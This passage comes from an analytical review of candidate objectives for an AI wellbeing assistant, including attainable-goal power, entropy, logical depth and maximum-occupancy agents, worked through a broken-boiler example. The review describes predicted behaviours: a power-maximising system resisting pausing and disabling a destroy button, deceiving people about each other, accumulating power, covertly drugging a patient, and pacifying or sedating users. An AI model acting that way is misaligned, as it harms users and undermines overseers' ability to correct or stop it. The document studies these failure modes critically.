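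The same formula would work much better if it measured which states the tenant could reach. If the states that count are the eight goals, each with a reachability of 1 in the baseline, SOOTHE gets a penalty of 0.5 for putting four of them out of reach, and SEDATE gets 0.875 for putting seven out of reach.

### Measuring from the user's side

Heitzig and Potham (2025), in *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, measure attainable-goal power in roughly this way, and they revised the measure in their August 2026 paper. They treat a goal *g* as a set of states, such as all the states in which the tenant has a better job. A person's capability to attain it from state *s* is

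*C*(*s*, *g*) = 1 if *s* is already in *g*, and otherwise γ × the expected value of *C* at the next step

Capability is 0 if the world stops before the person gets there. It is therefore the chance that the person would reach the goal, discounted for delay. With γ at 0.99, a goal that the person is certain to reach in ten steps has a capability of about 0.90. Individual power adds up the capabilities for all possible goals:

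*I* = log₂ Σ *C*(*s*, *g*)^ζ

The total inside the logarithm is the person's effective number of goals. The exponent ζ is greater than 1, which favours reliable choices. If ζ is 2, the value Heitzig and Potham prefer, two goals that a person can attain for certain contribute 1 each, for a total of 2 and a power of 1 bit. Four goals with a 50% chance of being attained contribute a quarter each, for a total of 1 and a power of 0 bits.

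The four policies in the boiler example score the same as they did for empowerment if the tenant can reach each goal quickly and with certainty. The new measure handles two difficult cases better because it models how the person would behave if they wanted each goal, including their habits and mistakes. A drowsy tenant who could physically pick up the phone, but probably wouldn't manage the call, loses power. So does a tenant who doesn't know that the functions of their light switches have been swapped, because they would press the wrong one.

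An assistant usually affects several people, so Heitzig and Potham combine their individual powers:

*P* = −log₂ Σ 2^(−ξ*I*), over all people

With ξ at 1, each person contributes 1 divided by their effective number of goals, and the assistant tries to keep the total low. Suppose the tenant and a neighbour can each attain two goals, so the total is ½ + ½ = 1. If the assistant takes away one of the neighbour's goals, the neighbour alone contributes 1, and no gain to the tenant can make up for it. With ξ at 3, even unlimited gains to seven people who started with two goals each could not compensate for taking away one of another person's last two goals. The assistant would therefore have a strong reason not to leave the neighbour without heating, provided it could estimate what the neighbour is able to do.

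To estimate long-term power, the assistant predicts *P* at each later step, gives distant steps less weight and averages over possible outcomes. It penalises periods of very low power more than it rewards periods of high power. It then chooses actions by soft maximisation, so better actions are more likely but not certain. The probability of an action is proportional to 2^(β*Q*), where *Q* is the long-term power, in bits, that the assistant expects to follow. At a β of 5, an action whose *Q* is one bit higher than another's is 32 times as likely.

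Heitzig and Potham choose soft maximisation because their formula will almost certainly miss some aspects of power, and full maximisation might sacrifice those aspects, as in Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's theorem. But a soft-maximising assistant will occasionally choose something terrible. In one of Heitzig and Potham's examples, a system that controls a switch able to destroy the world has a small chance of flipping it.

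Telling a language model not to maximise may not be enough. In a forum comment, Heitzig describes a bot that runs on Claude Opus 4.6 and has written instructions to increase human power but not to maximise it. The bot still often tells people it is trying to maximise human empowerment. Heitzig would rather hard-code the system's decision-making and use learned models only to perceive the world, predict it and evaluate what might happen.

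### Why the system never guesses the user's goals

The assistant in this scheme has a list of goals people might have, but it doesn't try to infer which ones its user has. Heitzig and Potham argue that people's goals change, that very different goals can explain the same behaviour, and that any prediction of someone's goals will be uncertain. Du and colleagues' experiment showed that a wrong guess can do harm. A general list of human goals might also come from a language model's existing knowledge, without collecting data on individuals.

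Using power as the whole objective also removes the incentive to pacify the user. The assistant gains nothing by changing what its user wants, because those wants do not affect the score. In the worked example, MAKE CONTENT and HELP tie at 3 bits, so the assistant has no reason to prefer HELP either. If the developer instead adds power to an objective that still counts distress, MAKE CONTENT again scores 22 points more than HELP, whatever weight power is given.

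A measure that ignores the user's actual goals gives every possible goal the same importance. If an assistant caused the tenant to lose their friends but got them into a gym, their measured power could stay the same. Krakovna and colleagues raise this objection to empowerment, and it also applies here. The penalty they propose would record the loss, because it adds up what has become harder to reach without subtracting what has become easier.

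The score also depends on how the developer divides up the list. If "redecorate the flat" appears as 50 colour schemes and "see friends" appears once, the assistant will give too much weight to paint colours. Heitzig and Potham recognise the problem and suggest making every possible state of the world a separate goal. That removes the developer's discretion, but it would again count every pattern of light bulbs, which the measure was meant to avoid. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues, who include Heitzig, add that a system maximising this kind of power could manipulate the choice of goals. They study that problem in a separate manuscript, and do not claim that any of the measures they compare is a safe objective by itself.

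Heitzig and Potham also mention a compromise, in which the assistant starts with no idea of its user's goals and gradually gives more weight to those that seem likely. This would make the boiler count for more than the paint. It would also give the assistant a reason to influence its own estimate, for instance by steering the tenant towards goals that are easy to reach.

### The coma pill

In the supplement to the 2025 paper, Heitzig and Potham work out what attainable-goal power implies for sedation. They consider an assistant that can give a person a pill that would put them in a permanent coma, and can take the pill back until the person swallows it.

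| The person's situation | Effective number of goals |
|---|---|
| Awake, without the pill | *x* |
| Awake, with the pill | *x* + *v* |
| In a coma | 1 (staying alive) |

The pill adds *v*, a number between 0 and 1, because entering a coma is one more thing the person could do. A person who has the pill takes it with probability *p* at each step. The assistant has to compare the small benefit of an extra option with the risk of losing nearly all the others.

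With Heitzig and Potham's settings, each step costs the assistant 1 divided by the effective number of goals. If *x* is 100 and *v* is 1, having the pill lowers the cost from 0.01 to about 0.0099, while a coma raises it to 1 for every step that follows. When *x* is large, the assistant supplies the pill only if

*p* < (1 − γ)/γ × *v*/*x*²

approximately, where γ is now the weight the assistant gives each step relative to the one before. At a γ of 0.99 and an *x* of 100, *p* must be below about *v*/1,000,000. The assistant will therefore hand over the pill only if it is almost certain that the person won't use it. An assistant that cared nothing for the future would always hand it over.

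Heitzig and Potham conclude that the assistant supplies the coma pill if the person is sufficiently rational and very unlikely to take it. These two conditions can conflict because *p* covers deliberate use as well as mistakes. Elsewhere in their framework, the assistant treats all possible goals as equally likely. If a permanent coma were one of about 100 possible goals, a perfectly rational person would want it, and take the pill, about 1% of the time. That is roughly 10,000 times the limit, so the assistant would withhold the pill even from someone who never made mistakes.

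The limit also depends on what else the person can do. For a tenant with eight attainable goals and a *v* of 1, the full formula allows the pill if the chance of taking it is below about 1 in 6,200 per step. For someone with only two attainable goals, the limit is about 1 in 300. The assistant is some 20 times more lenient with the person who has fewer options, because a coma would take fewer goals from them. Many people would want it to be most careful with that person. In the full framework, it would at least have a strong reason to give them more options first.

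### Rest, pain relief and paternalism

An assistant is paternalistic when it overrides or limits a person's choices for that person's own good. Heitzig and Potham's assistant would be paternalistic about the coma pill, since it refuses even someone who has thought hard about taking it. Asking for confirmation would not help, because someone who repeats the request probably means it and is therefore more likely to take the pill.

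The measure also leaves out pain, except where it limits what a person can do. Suppose freedom from pain is one goal on the list, and a patient in severe pain can attain eight others. A drug that relieves the pain but puts one of the eight out of reach leaves the total at eight, and one that puts two out of reach lowers it to seven. Relief adds one goal to the total however bad the pain is, but a patient might reasonably give up far more than one goal for it.

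However, the measure favours offering a drug over administering it. A patient with painkillers in the cupboard can choose a clear head or relief, so all nine goals stay open. An assistant that gives them the drug without asking makes that choice for them. This matches the common intuition that sedation should be available to those who want it. The measure departs from that intuition when a choice is permanent, as with the coma pill. If the person is at all likely to make such a choice, the assistant prefers not to offer it.

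Restoring distress to the objective makes pain count in proportion to its severity. If a drug lowers distress from 6 points a day to 2 for ten days, it saves 40 points. If it also halves the number of attainable goals, the loss is 1 bit, or 8 points at a weight of 8. The assistant would favour the drug, as most patients would. But it would also favour secretly putting the drug in the patient's tea, because the calculation doesn't include whether the patient agreed. A developer would have to add consent as a separate requirement.

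Rest is easier to accommodate, because the measure counts goals a person can reach later. Someone who sleeps for eight hours can reach the same goals eight hours later. At a γ of 0.99 an hour and a ζ of 2, this delay lowers their measured power by about 0.23 bits while they sleep, and a rested person makes fewer mistakes afterwards. An operation under anaesthetic can even raise long-term power if the patient recovers abilities they had lost.

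This leniency extends to temporary sedation. SEDATE scores badly in the worked example only because the example counts just the goals within reach during the ten days. If the user can still reach all eight goals once the drug wears off, and γ is 0.99 a day, ten days of sedation multiply each capability by about 0.90, and power falls from 3 bits to 2.71. The weight on power would then have to be about 79, instead of just under 8, for HELP to beat SEDATE. A developer could discount delays more steeply, but a long holiday or a slow recovery from illness would then score worse too, because the formula treats ten days of rest the user chose the same as ten days of sedation the assistant imposed.

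Heitzig and Potham also suggest using power as a limit. The assistant would pursue some other goal for its user, but could not take any action it expected to reduce people's long-term power below today's level. In the boiler example, a minimum of 3 bits rules out SOOTHE and SEDATE. If the assistant then minimised distress, it would choose MAKE CONTENT. The limit could also be more paternalistic than a weight, because it would forbid the assistant from helping with a demanding job, while a weight would only discourage that help.

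### What else such a system would do

Heitzig and Potham apply their objective to a series of small imagined cases to see what behaviour it would produce.

| Predicted behaviour | Support |
|---|---|
| Offers many options, but not too many | Formula for a toy case |
| Asks for confirmation before obeying | Formula and numerical results for a toy case |
| Commits itself in advance to how it will respond | Proof for one perfectly rational person |
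| Allows pausing but prevents its own destruction | Approximations and numerical results for a toy case |
| Shares resources equally | Toy cases in 2025, a hypothesis in 2026 |
| Gives people false beliefs about one another | Toy cases in 2025, a hypothesis in 2026 |
| Gains more power than the people it serves | Toy case in 2025, a hypothesis in 2026 |

An assistant that maximised empowerment would offer as many options as it could. One that maximised Heitzig and Potham's measure would stop at about (e^*b* − 1)/(ζ − 1), where *b* is how reliably the user chooses what they want. For a *b* of 3 and a ζ of 2, that is 19 options. With 19 options, though, the user would pick the one they want only about 53% of the time. Maximising the measure therefore gives the user more variety but leads to many mistakes, and an anxious user might well prefer a shorter menu.

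Asking for confirmation is useful because people give orders by mistake. The 2025 paper finds that an assistant should ask twice more before obeying if the person errs 10% of the time and γ is 0.99. The 2026 paper also counts the delay in the first round of questions, and concludes that the assistant should ask only once. The general prediction seems reasonable, but the number of times to ask evidently depends on small modelling choices.

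A robot can also raise a person's power by making commitments. If it has two unlabelled buttons, the person cannot tell which one will get them what they want, even if the robot has already decided what each will do. If the robot labels the buttons and sticks to the labels, the person can choose between them. This gives the robot a reason to follow instructions without having to guess what the person will ask for.

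The predictions about shutdown are more worrying. Pausing the system usually reduces what a person can do until they restart it, whereas destroying it removes its help permanently, so the system will usually disable a destroy button. It keeps a pause button working only if it expects the person to use it rarely. In one numerical example, the person could attain 100 goals with the system's help and 90 without, and the system left the button working if the chance of a press was below about 9% per step. According to Heitzig and Potham's approximation, that limit is 1 divided by the number of goals the person would lose during a pause, so a system has more reason to resist being paused when the user depends on it more. For a user who depended on it for 50 goals, the limit would be about 2% per step.

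False beliefs can raise the score too. In the example from 2025, two people each choose whether to cooperate. If both do, each has a 75% chance of attaining their goal. If only one does, that person's chance is one in three and the other is certain to succeed. If neither does, each has a one-in-six chance. Each person therefore does better by choosing the opposite of what they expect the other to choose. The system scores highest by convincing each that the other will refuse, so that both cooperate. The less fortunate person then does much better than if both had known the truth. Heitzig and Potham are unsure whether this is undesirable, since the system deceives people only when doing so increases their total power. But a user could reasonably object to an assistant that lies whenever lying gets them more options.

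A system may also become powerful by accident. Suppose it opens boxes of switches, some with labels that people can read and more with labels that only it can read. It hands over the ones people can read and keeps the rest, because handing over switches they can't use would delay opening the next box. The system ends up with more control than the person it serves. An assistant that did research and shared only the findings people could understand would gain control in the same way.

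Heitzig and Potham propose several extra terms for these problems. To discourage lies, the developer could penalise the gap between what people believe about others' behaviour and what the system predicts. To limit dependence, the system could plan as though it might stop working, or might become corrupt and start reducing people's power, which would give it a reason to leave people able to manage without it. Neither paper tests these additions.

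### Proofs and evidence

The mathematical results in the 2026 paper mostly concern the form of the measure. Heitzig and Potham list conditions that a measure of power should satisfy, and prove that certain formulas follow. For example, they require that adding an unattainable goal should leave the measure unchanged, and that the powers of two unconnected parts of life should add up. The proofs are only as persuasive as these conditions. One condition is that only the spread of capabilities should matter, not which goals they belong to, and anyone who thinks shelter is more important than paint will reject it. The proofs also leave some choices open, and Heitzig and Potham say they chose the discounted form of *C* because it was the simplest that fitted.

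The proof about commitments assumes a perfectly rational person and a system that always picks its best action, whereas the rest of the proposal assumes fallible people and soft maximisation. The other derivations show what the objective favours in situations with only a few states. They help to find problems, since a flaw in a simple case may well recur in a complicated one, but good behaviour in a simple case is much weaker evidence of good behaviour in a complicated one.

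The 2025 paper includes one experiment, in a small grid where a locked door stood between a simulated person and their goal. The robot did not know the goal, but in all five training runs it learned to fetch the key, unlock the door and step out of the way. This shows that the objective can produce help without the robot having to guess what the person wants. But the robot had no way to drug, deceive or persuade the person, so the experiment could not show whether the objective would lead it to pacify them.

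In August 2026, Heitzig and Potham announced a companion paper that would estimate power in larger settings and test the approach. The companion paper does not appear to have come out by early December. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues published a theoretical follow-up with small simulations in November, but it is not the test that Heitzig and Potham promised.

The follow-up offers a way to check on users of a deployed system. A developer would use the system's logs to estimate how often people achieve the goal they are pursuing, and how often a typical course of events would satisfy a goal by chance. Together, these rates give a minimum for how much an observer could learn about a person's goal from what happens. If there are eight equally likely goals and every outcome satisfies exactly one of them, a success rate of 90% gives at least 2.25 bits out of a possible 3. The minimum falls to 0.60 bits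 at a success rate of 50%, and to zero at one in eight, the rate expected by chance. A sustained fall in the minimum would be a warning that people were losing control.

Ruiz-Serra and colleagues recommend this only for monitoring, because rewarding a system for its own measurement would corrupt the measurement. The logs must also record what each person was trying to do. They could do this for a sedated tenant who kept trying and failing to phone the landlord, but not for a tenant whose assistant had talked them out of wanting anything, because that tenant would make no attempts to record.

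## Terms that preserve the complexity of the user's life

A tenant whom the assistant has talked out of every wish still has eight goals within reach, so MAKE CONTENT gets the full score under any term that counts options. But that tenant's days probably vary less than those of someone with friends to see and a course to finish, and may all be the same. A complexity term rewards the assistant for keeping the user's behaviour, life or surroundings varied or richly structured. Some versions measure what the user does, unlike empowerment and attainable-goal power, which measure what the user could do.

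### Why predictable users are easier to satisfy

An assistant that cannot foresee what its user will want has to guess. Suppose the tenant wants one of eight things each evening, all equally likely, and the assistant can prepare only one. If distress is 1 after a right guess and 4 after a wrong one, it averages about 3.6. If the assistant first narrows the tenant's tastes to two things, the average falls to 2.5, and with only one it falls to 1. The assistant has lowered distress only by making the tenant easier to predict, since the evenings it prepares are no better than before.

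Recommender systems, the software that picks which films or posts to show people, predict better if they make their users more predictable, a point that *Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences* (2022) credits to the computer scientist Stuart Russell. When such a system keeps learning from its users, it becomes hard to tell whether it has learned about them, they have changed by themselves, or it has taught them to behave in ways that suit its objective. *Performative Prediction* (2023) states more generally that a firm with no power over a population can improve its predictions only by learning more about people, while a firm with enough power can also steer them. Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, describe a closely related incentive to make people's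 preferences easier to satisfy.

In 2023, Catalin Mitelut, Ben Smith and Peter Vamplew argued that an optimiser may favour people who are predictable and whose social lives are simple. Friends make a life harder to predict because they cancel dinner, start quarrels and suggest trips, so an assistant that forecasts a user's mood will be right more often if the user sees fewer of them. Mitelut and his colleagues argue more broadly that AI systems can reshape what people intend, and that people have no biological or psychological mechanism that protects them from losing agency. A system could therefore do what its user intends at every step and still leave them with less control over their life. *Intent-aligned AI Systems Must Optimize for Agency Preservation* (2024), a later version of the paper, concludes that designers may need to optimise explicitly for people's long-term agency as a separate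 aim.

Mitelut, Smith and Vamplew also ran simulations in which a program recommended actions using temporal-difference learning. This method estimates the value of each action and, after each step, moves the estimate towards the reward received plus the predicted value of what comes next. Agency was lost in some simple environments. The simulations show that this can happen with an ordinary learning rule, without anyone building a system to manipulate people. They do not show how often it happens, whether real people would respond in the same way, or whether a complexity term would prevent it. As a safeguard, Mitelut, Smith and Vamplew propose that AI systems should increasingly judge whether an interaction preserves human agency. This is awkward because an assistant with a reason to simplify its user would be judging its own behaviour.

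An assistant doesn't always have an incentive to simplify its user. Monotony makes many people miserable, so an assistant rewarded for low distress gains nothing by making a user predictable if the user ends up bored. An assistant that got much better at reading people would have less need to simplify them. The danger is greatest when an assistant is good at influencing its user but bad at understanding them, or when it can also remove the boredom that monotony causes.

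### Entropy, Kolmogorov complexity and logical depth

The simplest measure is the entropy of behaviour. If *p*ᵢ is the share of time a person spends on activity *i*,

*H* = −Σ *p*ᵢ log₂ *p*ᵢ

Someone who divides their time evenly between eight activities has 3 bits of entropy, and someone who only ever does one thing has none. This version depends only on frequencies, not on the order of events.

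Kolmogorov complexity, the algorithmic complexity that Yudkowsky applied to human values, takes order into account. Here it is the length in bits of the shortest program that prints a record. That program is short if the record is full of patterns, and about as long as the record if there are none, because it then has to copy the record out in full.

The third measure, logical depth, comes from the physicist Charles Bennett and concerns time instead of length. A deep object takes a long time to compute from a near-minimal description. In *What increases when a self-organizing system organizes itself?*, Bennett (2012) defines an object as *d*-deep with *s* bits of significance if every program that produces it in fewer than *d* steps could be compressed by at least *s* bits. Programs that are much longer than necessary don't count as plausible explanations of where the object came from.

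A log of the tenant's phone could have one digit a minute, 1 if the phone is in use and 0 if it isn't. A million digits would cover nearly two years. The measures treat four possible logs as follows.

| Log | Entropy per digit | Shortest program | Logical depth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0000000000000000… | 0 bits | Very short | Shallow |
| 0101010101010101… | 1 bit | Very short | Shallow |
| 1101001000101101… (coin tosses) | About 1 bit | About a million bits | Shallow |
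| The second million binary digits of π | About 1 bit, as far as anyone can tell | Short | Possibly deep |

The frequency measure gives the highest score to both the coin tosses and the phone that goes on and off every minute, since both logs are half zeros and half ones. Counting longer blocks of digits would lower the alternating log's score but not the coin tosses' score. Kolmogorov complexity is low for the alternating log, because a one-line program can print it, but close to the maximum for the coin tosses. An assistant rewarded on either measure could score very well by having the tenant toss a coin every minute.

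Depth is low for both the constant log and the coin tosses because the shortest program for each runs quickly. A tiny program prints the log's zeros, while the program for the coin tosses is a long one that contains the digits and copies them out. For π, a program that copies out the digits doesn't count because it is nearly a million bits longer than necessary. The short program has to compute the digits, discard the first million and print the next million, which takes longer. Bennett uses a similar stretch of π as an example in *Complexity in the Universe*, but warns that nobody has proved it deep, since someone might find a short program that is also fast.

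Bennett settled on depth because it obeys a slow growth law, meaning that no quick process is likely to increase it much. One alternative he considered was the amount of information that distant parts of an object share, which is high for living things because every cell carries the same genome. But smashing a pane of glass also quickly creates a lot of shared information, because the broken faces fit each other.

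### What depth would protect

Depth is attractive because it resists noise, but the same mathematics makes it a poor safeguard for a user. Bennett notes that adding zeros to the end of a string hardly changes its depth. Sedation similarly adds a run of identical days to the record of a long and eventful life, so the whole record stays about as deep as it was.

Damage to the person may not lower the measured complexity either. Bennett wanted a measure that would count a dead body, a book or a fossil as complex, because each contains evidence of a long past. Even a single DNA molecule contains such evidence. That suits someone studying how life arose from simple chemistry, but it doesn't help a developer who wants the assistant to keep somebody alive and awake.

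Because of the slow growth law, however, ten days with a working boiler would add little to the depth that the tenant's genes, memories and habits have built up, so HELP would score about the same as SEDATE. A developer could measure only the depth of those ten days, but nobody knows whether ten ordinary days of dinners and coursework are deeper than ten days of television.

No algorithm can compute either Kolmogorov complexity or depth exactly for every string. Someone can prove with enough effort that a deep object is deep, but there is no general way to prove that a shallow one is shallow, so an auditor could never be sure of catching an assistant that had made its user's life shallow. Approximations exist for very short strings. *Correspondence and Independence of Numerical Evaluations of Algorithmic Information Measures* (2012) estimated Kolmogorov complexity by running a large set of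 small Turing machines (simple theoretical computers) and counting how often they produced each string. The estimates agreed with the sizes of the machines that produced the strings, and neither correlated with logical depth beyond what the theory predicts. This is encouraging evidence that complexity and depth differ and that estimates can be stable, but the strings were only a few binary digits long, far shorter than any description of a person's life.

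### Agents that seek variety

Entropy is much easier to calculate, and researchers have built agents that pursue it. Ramírez-Ruiz, Grytskyy and colleagues (2022), in *Complex behavior from intrinsic motivation to occupy future action-state path space*, propose the maximum occupancy principle, on which an agent's only goal is to keep doing varied things and reaching varied states. Food and safety matter because they let the agent carry on. The agent maximises

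*V* = the expected sum, over all future steps *t*, of γ^*t* × [α*H*(*A*|*s*) + β*H*(*S*′|*s*, *a*)]

The first entropy measures the variety of the agent's actions *A* in state *s*. The second measures its uncertainty about the next state *S*′ once it has chosen an action *a*. The weights α and β set how much each entropy counts, and γ discounts the future. A dead agent has only one action available, so it receives no further reward. The agent therefore avoids death without a separate instruction to survive.

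In one test, an agent lived in four connected rooms, each with food in a corner, and lost a unit of energy at every step. It roamed all four rooms when it had plenty of energy and went straight to the food when it ran low. An agent rewarded for eating spent most of its time beside one food source, and an agent that moved at random starved before it had seen much. In another test, a mouse lured a cat around an obstacle to clear the way to some food. The mouse that sought variety went clockwise and anticlockwise about equally often, while one rewarded for staying alive went clockwise 90% of the time.

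This is a decent answer to the dark room problem, at least for an agent acting on its own behalf, because sitting still in a corner scores very little. But the term weighted by β also rewards randomness that the agent can't control. When moves in one of the four rooms had random results, a larger β drew the agent into that room. Agents that gave more weight to the future spent less time there, because they couldn't reliably reach food.

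Kiefer (2025), in *Intrinsic motivation as constrained entropy maximization*, explains that empowerment subtracts the uncertainty that remains once the action is known, while maximum occupancy with a positive β adds it as a bonus. Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues point out that a negative β would make their maximum occupancy agent behave more like an empowered one.

In the experiment closest to an assistant's situation, the agent can walk to a lever that opens or closes a fence, which blocks a pet but not the agent. When β is 0, the fence is open about half the time, and the pet spends most of its time confined to the side where it started. When β is 1, the agent almost always leaves the fence open, giving up some variety in its own actions so that the pet can wander. Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues call this a basic form of altruism.

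However, the pet moves at random, and the agent would have treated a toy that rolled about at random the same way. If the pet always walked straight to its food bowl and the agent knew this, the pet's next position would be certain whether the fence was open or closed, so the agent would gain nothing from letting it through. The agent frees the pet only because the pet's movements are unpredictable. On the other hand, the same β would discourage the agent from drugging a pet that wandered, because a sleeping pet is entirely predictable, but it would not discourage a drug that made the pet stagger.

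*Belief-Based Maximum Occupancy Principle and Active Inference* (Mylonas and Moreno-Bote, 2026) extends the principle to agents that can't see everything. Its agent lives on a grid of 25 squares with two food sources in opposite corners, and can tell whether a source has food only by standing on it. The agent moves between the two, depending on its energy and on what it believes about the food. Agents that maximise empowerment, or that follow a version of Friston's free-energy principle, mostly stay near one source. This is further evidence that seeking entropy produces varied behaviour, but the grid has only one agent, so the experiment doesn't test how an agent would look after someone else.

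### Depth relative to human history

In 2014 Sebastian Benthall suggested giving depth a much larger job. His forum post, *Use logical depth relative to human history as objective function for superintelligence*, asks what anyone would want an all-powerful machine to optimise. Benthall's answer was something that would preserve human history and let it continue. Let *u* be the state of the universe, *h* a record of human history so far, *D*(*u*) the depth of the universe, and *D*(*u*/*h*) its depth for a computer that already has the record. The machine would maximise

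*f*(*u*) = *D*(*u*/*h*) / *D*(*u*)

Benthall meant this to favour futures that build on what humanity has worked out and to penalise computation that has nothing to do with humanity. He thought it might be too conservative and could lead to "unnecessary militancy against extra-terrestrial life".

A commenter, Manfred, asked why such a future should contain people. He said the machine could overwrite a human brain with a program for solving logic puzzles, or arrange its neurons to encode the running times of other programs. Benthall replied that this would increase *D*(*u*), which is in the denominator, and so lower the score. The next suggestion was a world where people serve as the parts of a giant computer. Benthall argued that the depth of the computer's results would not depend on its parts being human, and contrasted this world with one where everyone makes art about the human condition.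 But he began to wonder whether his formula would really give the second world a higher score.

The ratio of *D*(*u*/*h*) to *D*(*u*) probably doesn't favour futures that continue human history. Suppose human history has a depth of 40 and two possible futures each have a depth of 100. (Depth doesn't add up this neatly, but Benthall reasons in the same way.) The first future builds on everything in the human record, so having the record saves 40 and *D*(*u*/*h*) is 60. The second ignores humanity, so the record saves nothing and *D*(*u*/*h*) is 100. The ratio is 0.6 for the first future and 1 for the second. Benthall's first repair adds *D*(*h*) to the numerator, which raises the ratios to 1 and 1.4, so the future that abandons human history still scores higher.

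Later in the exchange, Benthall accepted that something was seriously wrong with the formulas and suggested maximising *D*(*u*) − *D*(*u*/*h*) instead. This gives 40 and 0, the right way round. But by his own rough inequality, the difference can't be much more than *D*(*h*), and an archive would be enough to reach that. If the future contained only a faithful copy of the human record, having the record would save almost all the work of producing the copy. Another commenter made nearly the same objection without the mathematics, asking why the machine shouldn't scan everyone's brain, lock the data in a vault and kill the living.

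Others doubted the whole approach. One asked how the formula would rank a future in which he stubs his toe a minute from now against one in which he doesn't. He argued that if it can't rank them, nobody can test it on a weak machine, because the weak machine wouldn't make anyone's life better. And if people produced more depth when in pain, a strong machine might torture them. Benthall answered that he was trying to prevent extinction, not create a utopia, and that humanity carries on even though people stub their toes all the time. That is a fair defence of his aim, but a wellbeing assistant deals with everyday problems such as stubbed toes and broken boilers, so its objective needs a term that distinguishes a warm flat from a cold one.

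### Would capable agents preserve complexity anyway?

Nobody would need to add a term for human complexity if capable AI systems had their own reasons to value it. *Instrumental Convergence to Complexity Preservation*, another forum post, offers the speculative hypothesis that they would. It argues that an agent learns by compressing data into the patterns behind it, and that a better understanding of the world makes the agent more likely to achieve any goal. Simulations only work out the consequences of what the agent already knows, so it needs complexity from outside. Most of the universe is empty or dull, and human civilisation is the richest known source of complexity. Even a machine whose only goal is to make paperclips should therefore keep people alive, because something it learns from them might help it beat a rival whose goal is to make screwdrivers. It should also leave people alone,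 because interfering with them would spoil the data.

The post supports this with examples of human behaviour, such as sterilising Mars probes and protecting isolated islanders from contact. But the people who do these things have human values, so their behaviour is weak evidence of how a machine without those values would act.

A commenter asked how likely it was that happy, undisturbed humans were the best possible source of novelty. A machine might get more from people it had enslaved, a more obedient species it had engineered, or a carefully designed chaotic device. The reply was that interference contaminates the data, much as training a language model on another model's output does. This is a reason not to meddle with people the machine is still studying, but it doesn't explain why the machine would keep them once it had learned what it needed, or why it would never value their land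 and energy more than their novelty. The post compares humanity to the silver mines of Potosí, an unfortunate choice because Spain worked those mines with forced labour.

Russell's point about predictable users suggests the opposite. A system rewarded for correct predictions benefits when people are simple, while one rewarded for discovering new patterns benefits when they are complicated. The incentive depends on the objective the developer chose, so it seems unsafe to assume that all capable systems will converge on either one. Even a system that benefits from complicated people would have no reason to help them if its objective were only to observe. It would record how a tenant coped with a broken boiler without calling the landlord.

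Christov-Moore, Juliani and colleagues (2025), in *The Conditions of Physical Embodiment Enable Generalization and Care*, argue more narrowly that an agent that can be damaged or destroyed has to keep its own options open over a long time. In a world shared with others, cooperation opens up futures that nobody could reach alone, so helping others stay capable can serve the agent's own survival. They outline a framework for studying this but present no experiment. The argument depends on the agent needing the people it protects, and an assistant with millions of users hardly needs any one of them.

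### Adding variety to the boiler assistant

None of these studies adds a complexity term to an assistant that optimises its user's wellbeing, but the boiler example can illustrate what such a term would reward. Suppose the assistant maximises −*D* + μ*H*, where *D* is again total distress, *H* is the entropy of the tenant's behaviour, and μ is the weight the developer gives that entropy.

Under HELP the tenant divides their time evenly between eight activities, which is 3 bits. SOOTHE leaves four activities, or 2 bits. A sedated tenant and a contented one each do only one thing, which is 0 bits. A new policy, HARRY, keeps the tenant on the move with false alarms, pointless errands and cancelled plans. The tenant then divides their time between 16 activities, which is 4 bits, but their distress stays at 6 a day, for a total of 60.

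| Policy | Score | μ = 0 | μ = 10 | μ = 40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HELP | −25 + 3μ | −25 | 5 | 95 |
| SOOTHE | −40 + 2μ | −40 | −20 | 40 |
| SEDATE | −2 | −2 | −2 | −2 |
| MAKE CONTENT | −3 | −3 | −3 | −3 |
| HARRY | −60 + 4μ | −60 | −20 | 100 |

As μ rises, HELP overtakes MAKE CONTENT first, then SEDATE once μ exceeds 23/3, or about 7.7. It stays ahead of HARRY until μ reaches 35. When μ is between these two values, the assistant repairs the boiler, which no weight on the empowerment term would make it do.

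The range depends heavily on how the developer counts activities. If HARRY could spread the tenant's time over 64 activities, it would have 6 bits and would overtake HELP at a weight of about 11.7. With 256 activities, it would overtake HELP at a weight of 7, before HELP had overtaken SEDATE, so no weight would make the assistant choose HELP. A sensible weight could also cause harm in other cases. Regular hours often help people with insomnia sleep better, but a regular bedtime makes behaviour less varied, so the assistant would have a small reason to advise against it.

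A more serious problem arises when the assistant combines contentment with a timetable. It first talks the tenant out of wanting anything, then leads them through eight scripted pastimes, such as jigsaws, quizzes and walks round the block, with equal time for each, and the tenant doesn't mind. Distress totals 3 and entropy is 3 bits, so the score is −3 + 3μ, which is 22 points more than HELP for every weight μ. This policy scores highest when μ is between 1/3 and 57, and HARRY scores highest above that.

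A stricter measure would give a lower score if the pastimes always came in the same order, but the assistant could shuffle them, which would make Kolmogorov complexity high as well. A better measure would count only the variety that remains once an observer knows the assistant's instructions to the tenant. The timetable would then score zero, since the instructions fully determine the tenant's day, while a tenant with a working boiler and their own plans would keep their 3 bits. But the assistant could get round this too, by persuading the tenant to choose each pastime by rolling a die.

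The developer might also combine variety with empowerment, since each seems to address a failure the other misses. HARRY gives the tenant plenty of variety, but little control if they can't influence the errands and alarms. MAKE CONTENT leaves the tenant in control but removes the variety. The contented tenant with the timetable has both control and variety, because they could still do any of the eight things they once cared about and they fill their days with eight others. With both terms in the objective, the timetable policy and HELP earn the same bonus whatever the weights, so the assistant still prefers the timetable by 22 points.

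## When the assistant changes what the user wants

A tenant who follows a full timetable but wants nothing scores well on both control and variety, because neither measure includes what the tenant wants. A developer could try to protect the user's wants directly by discouraging induced preference shifts, which are changes the assistant causes in what the user wants, such as talking a tenant out of wanting a warm flat. But teachers, doctors and friends also cause such shifts, often for the better. For example, someone who learns that their course is a scam will stop wanting to finish it.

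### A model with more than one judge

*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) starts with the example of a woman called Alice, who asks her assistant to refuse any future request for unhealthy food. Later she tells it to forget that and help her order fast food. The assistant has to decide whether to follow her earlier request or her later one.

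Their model extends the Markov decision process, the standard description of an agent's problem, which consists of states of the world, actions, the probabilities of what each action leads to, and a single reward function. Carroll and colleagues replace the single reward function with a family of them, one for each cognitive state θ that the person could be in. A cognitive state covers anything that affects the person's evaluations, including beliefs and emotions. In a dynamic reward Markov decision process, or DR-MDP, an action can change the person as well as the world:

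*T*(*s*′, θ′ | *s*, θ, *a*)

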